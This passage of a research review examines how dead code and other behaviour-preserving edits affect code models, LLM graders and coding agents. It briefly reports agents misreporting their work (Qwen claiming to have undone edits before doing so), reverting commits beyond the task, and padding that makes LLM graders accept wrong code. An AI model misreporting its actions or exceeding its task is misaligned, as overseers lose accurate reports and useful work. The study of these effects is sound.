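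Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour also compared the tokens that survived the shrinking with those that received the most attention. The overlap was 64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the transformer. Some tokens that mattered to the prediction therefore had fairly low attention weights, which is a reason not to rely too much on those weights. A diluted weight doesn't necessarily mean a weaker influence on the prediction.

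It is hard to say which clues a model should use to name a method. Vulnerability detection has a clearer standard, because researchers can check whether the flaw is still in the code. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) shrinks functions that a model has flagged as vulnerable. If the model still flags the shortened code after the flaw is gone, it must be responding to something else in that code.

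Shrinking a program shows which tokens are enough to produce the model's answer, but the model may use others when they are present. If a method contains three good clues and any one would do, the search may keep one and delete the other two. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) reports that models often give the same answer to a question after it has lost most of its words, even when people can no longer make sense of it. The paper advises researchers not to assume that flaws in the training data cause this behaviour. The shortened inputs are also unlike anything in normal use, so a model's answers to them may be a poor guide to how it handles complete programs.

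### Unfamiliar code

Le-Cong and colleagues tested whether strange-looking edits do more harm than natural ones. Based on their interviews with senior developers, they defined an edit as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions. Ten other developers then judged 1,098 edits to 220 faulty Java programs, with five people rating each edit.

At least four of the five raters called 58.4% of the edits natural and 19.5% unnatural. Their overall agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers then ran seven repair tools on the original and edited programs. They counted a prediction as changed only if the patch moved from one category to another among wrong, able to pass the tests, and fully correct.

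Natural edits caused 52.4% of the changed predictions, slightly less than their share of all edits. Unnatural edits caused 24.6%, slightly more than their share. An unnatural edit was therefore about 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to change the prediction. The unfamiliarity of an edit may well matter, but most of the changes came from natural edits.

Keeping only the natural edits affected repair tools very differently. When Le-Cong and colleagues did this, InCoder's drop in correct repairs shrank from 9.0% to 1.5%, but RepairLLaMA's barely changed, from 23.2% to 23.1%. Unnatural edits seem to explain most of InCoder's losses and almost none of RepairLLaMA's.

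Even the factor of 1.4 may not be due to unnaturalness. Edits that rearranged whole statements were unnatural in 62.4% of cases, but they also changed more of the program's structure than renaming did. Comparing only natural edits avoids some of this problem. For all seven tools, results changed on a larger share of programs after natural edits to expressions, such as replacing `i++` with `i += 1`, than after natural renaming. For RepairLLaMA, the shares were 37.7% and 22.4%. The comparison is rough because the two groups covered different programs (61 and 192, respectively), but it suggests that the kind of edit matters even when developers find the result natural.

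None of this tests dead code directly. Le-Cong and colleagues considered only edits that affect the faulty lines, so they left out the unused string from earlier studies. Their list included splitting a declaration, but that edit applied to none of the bugs. It also included merging two declarations, but they grouped that with other edits to expressions. Their results make it less likely that strangeness explains most failures after trivial edits, but can't rule it out for dead code like `if (false) { total = -1; }`.

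Le-Cong and colleagues also compared the developers' judgements with how surprising the code was to language models. They measured surprise by *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *p* over the tokens in a program, where *p* is the probability that a language model gave each token. They then used the increase in cross-entropy from the original program to the edited one to predict the developers' judgements. Given one natural and one unnatural edit, this measure ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surprise to a model therefore overlaps with what people find strange, but researchers testing unfamiliarity should measure both.

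### Telling the causes apart

The effect of chosen names and the shrinking results fit the view that models rely on surface patterns. Truncation doesn't support that view, because the model never receives the code that was cut off. The effects of dilution and shifted positions come from how a model processes its input, and they could occur even in a model that handles short programs well. On the reliability view, all of these causes count equally.

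The *ReCode* results are also consistent with the models having memorised the benchmark. Each prompt contained the first half of a published solution, and a strange block of code there might have stopped a model from reproducing the second half. The results would be the same if the model treated the function as finished, or if some prompts didn't compile.

A controlled experiment would start from one program and change one feature of the dead code at a time:

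| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| `int spare = 42;` and `int closeWindow = 42;` in the same place | A misleading word |
| One neutral dead store and twenty | Dilution and length |
| The same dead store at the top, in the middle and at the end | Position |
| A common form of dead code and a rare one, with the same names and length | Unfamiliarity |
| The same edit in an old public program and in a newly written one | Recall |

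The names in the first comparison should have the same number of tokens, and every version should fit well within the model's token limit. The old and new programs in the last comparison should be equally difficult. Researchers should also record the model's confidence before the edit, and run the unedited program several times to see how often the answer changes without an edit. Output prediction would be the safest task for these tests.

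## Large language models answering a single question about code

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report effects of dead code on large language models ranging from none to failure in four out of five cases. The choice of models and tasks explains some of this variation, but the way researchers ran the tests explains more. The most important differences are whether a model could work through the code before answering and whether the researchers checked how often its answers change when the code is not edited.

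### Inserted code and output prediction

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested 17 general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 on output prediction. They used 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 LiveCodeBench programs, and they report inserted code separately from other edits, which few studies do. Their insertion edit is much heavier than one dead store. It declares global variables that share a name with the function's own variables, adds blocks that can't run, and adds functions that would loop for ever if anything called them. Applied to a Python version of the array method, it might give this:

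```python
a = 59

def total(a):
    while False:
        temp = a
    def f1():
        f2()
    def f2():
        f1()
    t = 0
    for x in a:
        t += x
    return t
```

The function still returns 15 for the array 4, 5, 6, because the `a` inside it is a different variable from the one that holds 59. One *CodeCrash* template isn't quite inert, because its condition is a `print` call, which always counts as false but prints a line if the program reaches it. The model only has to predict the return value, which stays the same.

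The models had to answer without writing out any steps. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost on average from each edit.

| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert unused code | 7.99 | 3.89 | 6.46 |
| Rename functions and variables | 2.38 | 8.20 | 4.56 |
| Rewrite conditions in a roundabout way | 1.47 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| All three together | 13.17 | 15.50 | 14.04 |
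| Add misleading comments | 11.98 | 15.96 | 13.47 |

Scores barely varied over three runs, so the average loss of 6.46 points isn't due to chance. But the loss differed a lot between models. On CRUXEval, inserted code lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 15.5 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by only 4.6.

Inserted code did about half as much damage as misleading comments, which make false claims, such as that an essential variable is redundant. Dead code is at worst a distraction. Lam and colleagues think inserted code did less harm on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval because LiveCodeBench programs have meaningful names, which this edit leaves in place. Program length could also explain the difference, if the same additions make up a larger share of a short CRUXEval function.

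Reasoning step by step before answering cut the average loss across the 17 models from 25% to 15% of the original score, and GPT-4o's loss from 20% to 5%. *CodeCrash* measured this only with the three code edits pooled, and *TREAT* (2025), a broader set of reliability tests that reuses *CodeCrash*, also pools them. Step-by-step reasoning should help with dead code, because a model that follows execution line by line can determine that the condition in `while False` fails and ignore the block. But the model has to follow the steps correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, lost a larger share of its score with step-by-step answers than without them.

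Three models trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored almost the same under the pooled edits, with changes between −1.75 and +0.12 points. However, they wrote 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens per question, so for models like these the edits may increase the computation per answer more than the risk of a wrong answer.

### GPT-5.2 and the exact benchmark question

Spiess and colleagues later tested 14 models on edited CRUXEval functions. Scores fell from 99.24% to 76.40% for GPT-5.2, from 99.24% to 95.79% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 97.20% to 87.92% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Among the 11 open models, only three had score changes larger than chance would readily explain, and three of the 11 scored higher on the edited programs.

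Dead-code insertion is one of four edits pooled in these figures. The others swap the two sides of an expression, swap the branches of an `if`, and exchange `for` and `while`. The totals are therefore little help in judging the effect of dead code. If each edit supplied a quarter of the programs, Gemini's loss of 3.45 points could mean that dead code caused no loss, or that it caused a loss of nearly 14 points and the other edits caused none.

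A bigger problem with GPT-5.2's 23-point drop is that the model did about as badly in other tests in the same paper, where Spiess and colleagues left the programs alone and changed something else.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.24% | 97.20% | 99.24% |
| The program (four pooled edits) | 76.40% | 87.92% | 95.79% |
| The program (variable names only) | 75.75% | 93.88% | 98.37% |
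| The input | 79.61% | 96.61% | 99.36% |
| The instructions | 76.17% | 97.08% | 99.42% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the 800 functions, but the models' scores on the unchanged questions were almost the same on this subset as on all 800. For the last row, Spiess and colleagues kept the original programs and inputs and rewrote only the prompt. They told the models to track types carefully and to report an exception if the code raised one, and they replaced one of the worked examples. GPT-5.2 then wrongly predicted exceptions in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the rest of the drop.

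GPT-5.2 scored 99% only when the program, the input and the instructions all matched the published benchmark, and 76% to 80% when any one of them changed. This suggests that its ordinary ability under these settings was around 76% to 80%, and that the 99% depended on the exact benchmark question. Spiess and colleagues do not draw this inference. The model may have seen the questions in training, or something else about the first run may have been different. If the inference is right, the edits caused far less than the full 23-point drop. Running the edited programs with the rewritten prompt would test this, because a score of about 76% would mean that the edits had almost no effect on GPT-5.2.

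Oddly, GPT-5.2 also did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, and the reasoning setting may be the cause. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings of each company's interface and don't report how much reasoning these allowed. According to *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, the later GPT-5.4 defaulted to a reasoning effort of "none". If GPT-5.2 had the same default, it answered immediately, like the 17 models in *CodeCrash*, the best of which scored about 71% on the original CRUXEval questions. GPT-5 Nano's 97% is within the 93% to 98% range that the reasoning models scored there. Spiess and colleagues instead suggest that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust, but they don't test this.

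The results for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro are easier to interpret because new inputs and new instructions hardly affected either model. On the edited programs, GPT-5 Nano lost about 9 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 3, both more than chance would explain. These losses are the study's best evidence of how the pooled edits affect a strong model. But Gemini's robustness may not extend to other edits. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, who inserted no dead code, report some of their largest drops for Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2.

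### Spotting faulty refactorings

In April 2026, Gheyi and colleagues found almost no effect on a different task. They collected 226 real bugs in the refactoring tools of three Java editors and showed models each program before and after the faulty change. The model had to decide whether the new version failed to compile or behaved differently. If it chose different behaviour, it also had to write a test exposing the difference.

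Gheyi and colleagues then made one kind of inert addition to each original program. They added an unused field, import, local variable or class to 186 programs and a comment to the other 40. GPT-5.4's score rose from 93.8% to 94.2%, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, fell from 80.5% to 80.1%, a difference of one program in each case.

A small net change can hide many individual ones, as it did with the early networks. But they also ran each model five times on the unedited programs, so it is possible to compare the effect of an edit with the effect of simply asking again. Their published rates and lists of failed cases imply these counts:

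| Compared with the first run | GPT-5.4: right → wrong | GPT-5.4: wrong → right | GPT-OSS-20B: right → wrong | GPT-OSS-20B: wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run, no edit | 2 | 4 | 23 | 12 |
| Run on the edited programs | 3 | 4 | 23 | 22 |

GPT-OSS-20B first answered 182 cases correctly, then got 23 of them wrong after the edits. It also got 23 wrong when Gheyi and colleagues repeated the original questions with unedited programs. A researcher who retested only the correctly answered cases, and only with edited programs, would have blamed the edits for all 23 errors.

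However, this was a mild test, because the second program in each pair stayed unedited. In 185 of the 226 cases, the fault is that the second program doesn't compile, which a model can discover without reading the first. Dead code could affect the correct reasoning only in the other 41 cases, where behaviour changed. In those cases, GPT-5.4 went from 38 correct answers to 37 and GPT-OSS-20B from 38 to 39. The programs were also short, averaging 11 lines.

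Every case in the benchmark is a real bug, so the scores don't show whether a model raises false alarms. A program that always answered "compilation error" would score 82%, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B. Results on the 41 behaviour cases are more convincing because a model is unlikely to write a working test by luck.

Gheyi and colleagues also count errors by type of edit. Of GPT-5.4's 13 errors after editing, 5 were on programs with added unused local variables and none were on programs with added comments. But each program received only one kind of edit, and GPT-5.4 had already failed on 10 of those 13 programs before they were edited, so these counts are weak evidence about which edit is worse.

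### Finding a faulty line

The largest reported effect comes from *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, which Haroon and colleagues presented at the software-testing conference ICST in May 2026. They planted simple one-line faults, such as a loop that stops one step early, in 1,307 Python and Java programs. They then asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to give the number of the faulty line. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whenever a model answered correctly, they edited that program and asked the model again.

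After dead-code insertion, the models found 20.38% of the faults they had found before, compared with 25.63% after misleading comments and 29.02% after misleading variable names. Across all the edits, the models failed in 78% of cases. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is tied to features of the code that don't affect its behaviour.

Some of those first answers may have been lucky, a risk noted earlier for this design, and Haroon and colleagues report no second run on the unedited programs. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* points out, a model can give different answers to identical prompts even when its settings are meant to prevent this. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding the fault in half of the programs and a 10% chance in the other half. It finds 30% of the faults on the first try. If the researchers asked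 again about only those successes, without editing anything, it would find fewer than half of them:

```
share found again = (0.5² + 0.1²) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.43
```

In this example, 57% of the successes would turn into failures without any edit. The real models' success rates on the first try were often as low as the one in this example or lower. Depending on the language and the type of fault, Llama 3.1 found 6% to 16% of the faults and GPT-4o found 17% to 33%. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would not have this problem, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 78% is due to chance.

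The results for repeated edits also raise doubts about whether the edits caused the failures. Averaged over the models, 42.88% of the successes in Python remained after one application of an edit, and 29.34% remained after eight. The share therefore fell by about 57 percentage points with the first application and by only about 14 more with the next seven together. Failures that would have happened without the edits would produce a pattern like this, but so would a large group of fragile answers that any edit could change.

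Comparing the edits with one another largely avoids the problem, because each edit was tested on programs that the model had already solved. The models still solved about 9 percentage points fewer of these programs after dead code was inserted than after names were made misleading, which suggests that dead code causes some failures beyond those due to chance.

But the answer is a line number, so inserting code above the fault changes it, while renaming does not. A model that finds the right statement but miscounts the lines gets no credit. Reordering the functions in the Java programs, which moves many lines without adding code, cut accuracy by 83%. Asking for the text of the faulty line instead of its number would avoid this problem.

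Some of the harm clearly comes from distraction, though. In one car simulation program, the fault was in the line that moves the car vertically. The inserted dead code contained a function for logging sensor readings, and the model identified the logging call as the fault.

### Grading padded programs

Some developers use language models to judge whether code is correct when they have no tests to run. Dead code doesn't change whether a program is correct, so a good grader should ignore it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. For each problem, they chose one correct and one incorrect human solution and asked six models to judge them. They then copied a function from a correct answer to a different problem and added it, uncalled, at the top of each solution.

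One such function shifted accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction. On the Python solutions, GPT-4o rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient. False comments describing a different task shifted accuracy by 15.3 points on average.

When Moon and colleagues added more functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more and more of the Python solutions, including wrong ones:

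| Uncalled functions added | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.0%, because half of the solutions were correct and the extra leniency improved accuracy on those. But adding eight unused functions to a wrong solution would raise its chance of passing from about 37% to 53%.

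It isn't clear whether the dead code itself causes this effect. Adding eight functions made the programs more than five times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent sophistication from that of length. A test that added the same amount of neutral text would help to separate the two. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) finds that models grading code also often change their verdicts in response to cues in the prompt, even when the code is identical.

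### How much of this is recall?

Memorisation of the benchmark would explain GPT-5.2's results on CRUXEval, but it explains the other results less well. Haroon and colleagues planted new faults, so the models can't have memorised the answers, although they may have seen the original programs. The 17 models in *CodeCrash* answered only 35% to 74% of the original questions correctly, so they can hardly have memorised the benchmarks.

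*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* looks for recall more directly by comparing bugs within Defects4J, the old Java benchmark on which De Koning and colleagues saw repair rates fall. This is a better test because Defects4J may differ from the newer benchmark in more than age. They estimate how familiar the code is to each model from its *negative log-likelihood*, which, like the cross-entropy described earlier, measures how poorly the model predicts the code. They convert it into a percentile rank for each model, because the raw values aren't comparable between models, and then calculate a rank correlation between familiarity and the drop in repair success after editing.

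If recall had inflated the scores, they should drop most on the most familiar bugs. General fragility would not obviously produce that pattern. But the pattern would not prove recall, because short, conventional code is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, and bugs in such code may be easier to repair. The model would then have more successes to lose on the "familiar" bugs, whatever caused the losses.

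A single dead store also probably wouldn't disrupt recall. *CodeMorph* (2025), which edits code that a model is known to have seen in training, reports that single edits had limited effect and then combines several. Gheyi and colleagues warn that their stable results don't show that the models had not seen the bugs before. Many of the bug reports had been public for years, and the edited programs still closely resemble the originals.

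*Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tests how well seven models add logging statements to code in six languages. After broader surface rewrites of the code, scores moved slightly in both directions. On one measure, scores for C++ fell by 0.048, while on another, scores for C#, JavaScript and Java rose by 0.039 to 0.059. These changes give little sign of recall, since most scores should have fallen if the models had relied mainly on the exact text.

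### Why light and heavy edits give different results

Whether the models used reasoning can't explain all of the disagreement. GPT-5.4 answered the refactoring questions without reasoning and its score didn't drop, while the 17 models in *CodeCrash* also answered without reasoning and lost 6.46 points when code was inserted. The refactoring study made one small addition per program, usually where it had no bearing on the fault. *CodeCrash* added several pieces of code to the function whose output the model had to predict, and some of them reused the function's variable names.

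GPT-5.4 is also at least a year newer than most of those models, and it may be better at ignoring irrelevant code. *CodeCrash* provides only weak evidence for this. It reports that larger models are generally more robust, but bases this on a weighted mix of code edits and misleading text. For inserted code alone, Llama 3.1 lost about 9% of its original CRUXEval score at each of three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). Qwen2.5's loss fell from 30% at 7 billion parameters to 10% at 32 billion, but was 18% at 72 billion.

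Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the edit would require running GPT-5.4 on the heavy insertions, with reasoning on and off. The version of GPT-5.4 tested dates from March 2026 and is the newest model that any of these studies tested with dead code. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and the models tested on finding faulty lines and grading date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are not safe estimates for models released later in 2026.

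## Coding agents working in repositories with dead code

Unlike a model that answers a single question from the text alone, a coding agent can run the code. If it is unsure whether the array method adds `spare` to the total, it can call the method with 4, 5, 6 and see that it returns 15. If its patch is wrong, a failing test may reveal the error, and the agent can try again. Dead code should therefore mislead an agent less often than a model that can only read. But in a large project the agent must first find the bug, usually by searching for words from the bug report, and the results will include any dead code that contains those words.

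### What running the code adds

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task with and without tools. They planted 610 one-line faults in short Python solutions to programming puzzles and asked three models, Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, to identify the faulty line. They also tested the models on edited versions of each program. One set of edits inserted dead code and pointless warning comments, wrapped statements in conditions that are always true, and split up expressions. Together, these edits made a typical program five times as long.

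Without tools, the models found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults in the original programs and 96.7% to 99.9% in the edited ones. The distracting insertions had little effect, and most of the decline came from rewritten loops and doubly negated conditions. On a very similar task, Haroon and colleagues reported that older models failed in 78% of cases after an edit, but that figure is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

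When instructed to run the program before deciding, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made about 60% fewer errors on the edited programs. Sol 6.1 already made almost no errors without this instruction. However, running the program first meant that the agents used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When Daxerer and colleagues made the tools optional, the agents almost never stepped through the code in the debugger. They ran short scripts or just answered, and still got most of the reduction in errors.

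These programs were short and came with an exact description of what they should do. The agents never had to search for the right file.

### Why one failed run proves little

Coding agents rarely behave the same way when a run is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real fault reports from public software projects, running each configuration ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run, but they estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

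In one example, a model worked twice on the same fault in the web framework Django, at a setting meant to make its output repeatable. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

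Suppose an agent solves a task on 80% of its runs, with or without dead code. If it runs once on each version, it will succeed on the original and fail on the edited version 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Results vary between runs on many tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

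The remedy is to repeat the runs and compare averages. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the standard rule is roughly:

```
runs needed on each side ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of one run's score
                                 / difference to detect)²
```

Bjarnason and colleagues typically saw a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, or 4,500 task attempts, on each side of the comparison, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

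### An experiment with decoys

Mahmud and colleagues designed their study around this problem, using 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. Of the two scaffolds they used, mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can hand work to sub-agents. They ran each scaffold with Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, making eight agents. For every task, each agent made 20 runs on the original project and one run on each of 20 edited versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

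Each edited version combines three types of edit, drawn at random from a catalogue of 14. Three of the 14 add dead code. One inserts an `if False` block with a dummy assignment. The other two plant decoys: the model under test lists the strings and method names mentioned in the fault report, and the editing program copies up to five of them into unread strings or uncalled methods. Here is an invented example for a report that `parse_date` rejects good dates with the message "invalid date":

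```python
def format_title(text):
    label = "invalid date"                   # unread string
    return text.strip().title()

class Reader:
    def parse_date(self, *args, **kwargs):   # uncalled method
        if False:
            value = 0
```

A search for either term now finds these lines as well as the real code. The other eleven edits include swapped branches, rewritten loops, renamed variables and conditions that are always true. Another splits strings in two, so a search for the full message no longer finds it.

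The edits are random because the procedure doesn't depend on how the agent responds, but they are denser than ordinary leftover code and closer to the fault. In every version, the procedure edits the files that the known correct patch changes, plus a random share of the others. Within each chosen file, it applies each kind of edit in about 70% of the places where that edit fits. The edits typically targeted about 7% of a project's source lines.

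A run *resolves* a task if its patch passes all the task's tests, and the *resolve rate* is the share of runs that do so. Mahmud and colleagues measure the effect of the edits as a drop in this rate:

```
drop for one task        = resolve rate on the original
                           − resolve rate on the edited versions
drop for a configuration = average of these drops over its tasks
```

If an agent resolves a task in 18 of 20 runs on the original version and 16 of 20 on the edited versions, the drop is 10 percentage points. Each of the 16 configurations is one model in one scaffold on one benchmark.

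Running each edited version only once gives the most precise estimate of the average resolve rate for a given number of runs. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimate is (K × V + W) / R, where V is the variance between versions and W is the average variance between runs on the same version. For a fixed R, this is smallest when K is 1. With V = 0.02 and W = 0.14, for example, 20 versions run once give a standard error of 8.9 points, while four versions run five times give 11.0. However, one run can't show whether a particular version is unusually hard, so the study provides no worst-case accuracy.

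### How far resolve rates fell

Resolve rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. If the edits had no effect, rates would fall in 13 or more configurations only about 1% of the time. In six configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The table averages the four models.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolve rate on the originals | Average drop |
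|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.25 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.65 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

The average drop across all 16 configurations is about 2.1 points, and this estimate is more reliable than the one for any single configuration. If these agents vary as much as the ones Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard error is about 2 points for one configuration and about 0.5 for the average of all 16. Mahmud and colleagues also note that their intervals are approximate. An exact but very cautious method would have a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is more than the largest drop they saw.

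They conclude that no ranking of the models by robustness holds across scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.2). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent but was the least affected model in OpenCode. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, because with standard errors near 2 points even four equally robust models would often change places. Still, it would be unwise to choose a model for its robustness based on a test in a different scaffold. The edits barely changed the ranking by resolve rate, reversing the order of only one pair of models, which had been 0.2 points apart.

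Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop, which implies an average drop of nearly 40 points on those three and about 2.5 on the other 23. Some scores rose. MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better on the edited versions of a task from the plotting library seaborn. Most of these individual figures are unreliable. Of the 432 combinations of task and agent, 14 had an interval that excluded zero, and chance alone could produce as many as 22. No task showed a drop for all eight agents.

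Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved, which leaves more room for success rates to fall than to rise. They then ran the original tasks 20 more times, so lucky first successes don't inflate the drop the way they may have in the study by Haroon and colleagues.

### Added cost

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show when an agent does more work to reach the same result. Mahmud and colleagues therefore also compared steps and token costs, counting only runs that resolved the task so that long failed runs wouldn't distort the comparison. The edits raised the number of steps by up to 9.9% and the cost by up to 23.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose in all eight configurations. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose in all four configurations that used OpenCode and hardly changed in the four that used mini-SWE agent.

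Part of this increase would occur even if the dead code did not confuse the agent. Inserted code makes files longer, and every token the agent reads is billed, often again at each later step when the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model. The cost per step rose in 12 of the 16 configurations, which fits this explanation. A researcher could measure how much the dead code misled the agents by comparing its effect with that of an equal amount of code that the project uses.

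Step counts can also be misleading. On edited versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent took 19.8% fewer steps, but it wrote about twice as much at each step and its total cost rose by 4.0%.

### How agents reacted to the edits

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely. They picked 12 by hand, mostly for unusual features such as a large drop, and chose the other eight after a language model had screened 115 failed runs for signs that the edits mattered. Because of this selection, the 20 runs are examples of what can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

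The clearest case of harm from dead code occurred when Opus 4.5 was working on Open Library, a library catalogue. It searched for a keyword from the bug report, and the results misled it because they included several decoy strings that the program never reads. A person running the same search would have seen the same false matches, but could usually have dismissed them by glancing at the surrounding lines.

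Other agents noticed the edits and acted on them. On the web browser qutebrowser, Opus 4.5 worked out what the artificial always-true conditions meant and cleaned them up in its patch. Such cleanup changes more lines, so more can go wrong. On the same project, MiniMax checked the version history, saw that the latest commit had added the strange code, and restored the earlier version before finishing its work. On the plotting library Matplotlib, Qwen reported several times that it had undone the edits before it actually did.

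Reverting the edits makes the test less informative, because the agent ends up working on the original code. Agents did this so often in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of files with decoys. Reverting also depends on all the edits having arrived in one recent commit, which is an artificial feature of the experiment. In real repositories, leftover code accumulates over years in commits that also contain useful work, and an agent that reverted those commits would do serious damage by removing that work.

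Kimi made a different mistake on the testing tool pytest. When a test failed on code that contained one of the split strings, Kimi attributed the failure to the string, concluded that its patch was correct and submitted it, although the patch was wrong. Running tests helps an agent only if it interprets the failures correctly, and strange code nearby gives it another possible explanation for them. In contrast, Opus 4.5 repeatedly read edited code in the Requests library without mentioning anything odd about it.

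### How much of the drop comes from dead code

Nobody knows how dead code by itself affects coding agents. Mahmud and colleagues describe a version of the experiment that applies one type of edit at a time and another that fills the relevant files with decoys, but they ran neither, and they report no results by type of edit.

The existing runs could be used to test whether dead code does more harm than the other edits. When three edit types are drawn at random from 14, the chance of getting none of the three dead-code types is (11 × 10 × 9) / (14 × 13 × 12), or 45%. So about 55% of the edited versions should include dead code, which is roughly 4,700 of the 8,640 runs on edited versions. Because the draw was random, comparing these runs with the rest would be a fair test. It would not show what dead code does alone, since nearly every version with dead code also contains another type of edit.

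*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate figure for dead code, but for a different task. Agents looked for security flaws by reading code that they were not allowed to run. Six simple edits, including dead-code insertion, lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 26.9%. For one agent, dead code alone lowered it from 63.3% to 46.7%. Those two rates match 19 and 14 successes in 30 runs, and if that is where they come from, the difference could well be chance.

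### Agents and edits without dead code

In a master's thesis, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) found no general loss of performance on edited code, but none of the edits added dead code. Drăgoi tested Claude Code and Codex, two widely used commercial agents, on 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten runs per version. The first edited version renamed about 900 identifiers per task, the second also restructured the control flow, and the third also reordered the methods.

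Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the edited versions, while Codex's changed by between −0.3 and +1.3. None of these differences was statistically significant. Scores varied more between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. For each type of edited version, Drăgoi also showed that scores stayed within 2.5 points of the original on 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The results for the remaining tasks were inconclusive. Average costs stayed within 7% of the original, but single runs varied widely. On one fully edited task, ten runs earned the same score using between 1.7 and 19.1 million tokens.

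This doesn't contradict the results of Mahmud and colleagues, because a 2-point drop could easily go unnoticed in an experiment of this size. Drăgoi also scored patches more leniently, by the share of tests passed. A patch that passed 199 of 200 tests scored 99.5%, while Mahmud and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. After the renaming, a language model put the new names into the fault report as well, so searching for a name from the report still led to the right code. Decoys interfere with that search, so they could plausibly do harm even where thorough renaming does none.

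In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found large drops in agents' resolve rates without adding dead code. They reworded the fault reports, renamed files and identifiers throughout each project, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the fault. Resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming did the most harm of the changes they tested separately. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into finding their way around the project. However, GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.27% of 110 tasks published after its release, both with and without the edits. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the old projects had raised the original scores.

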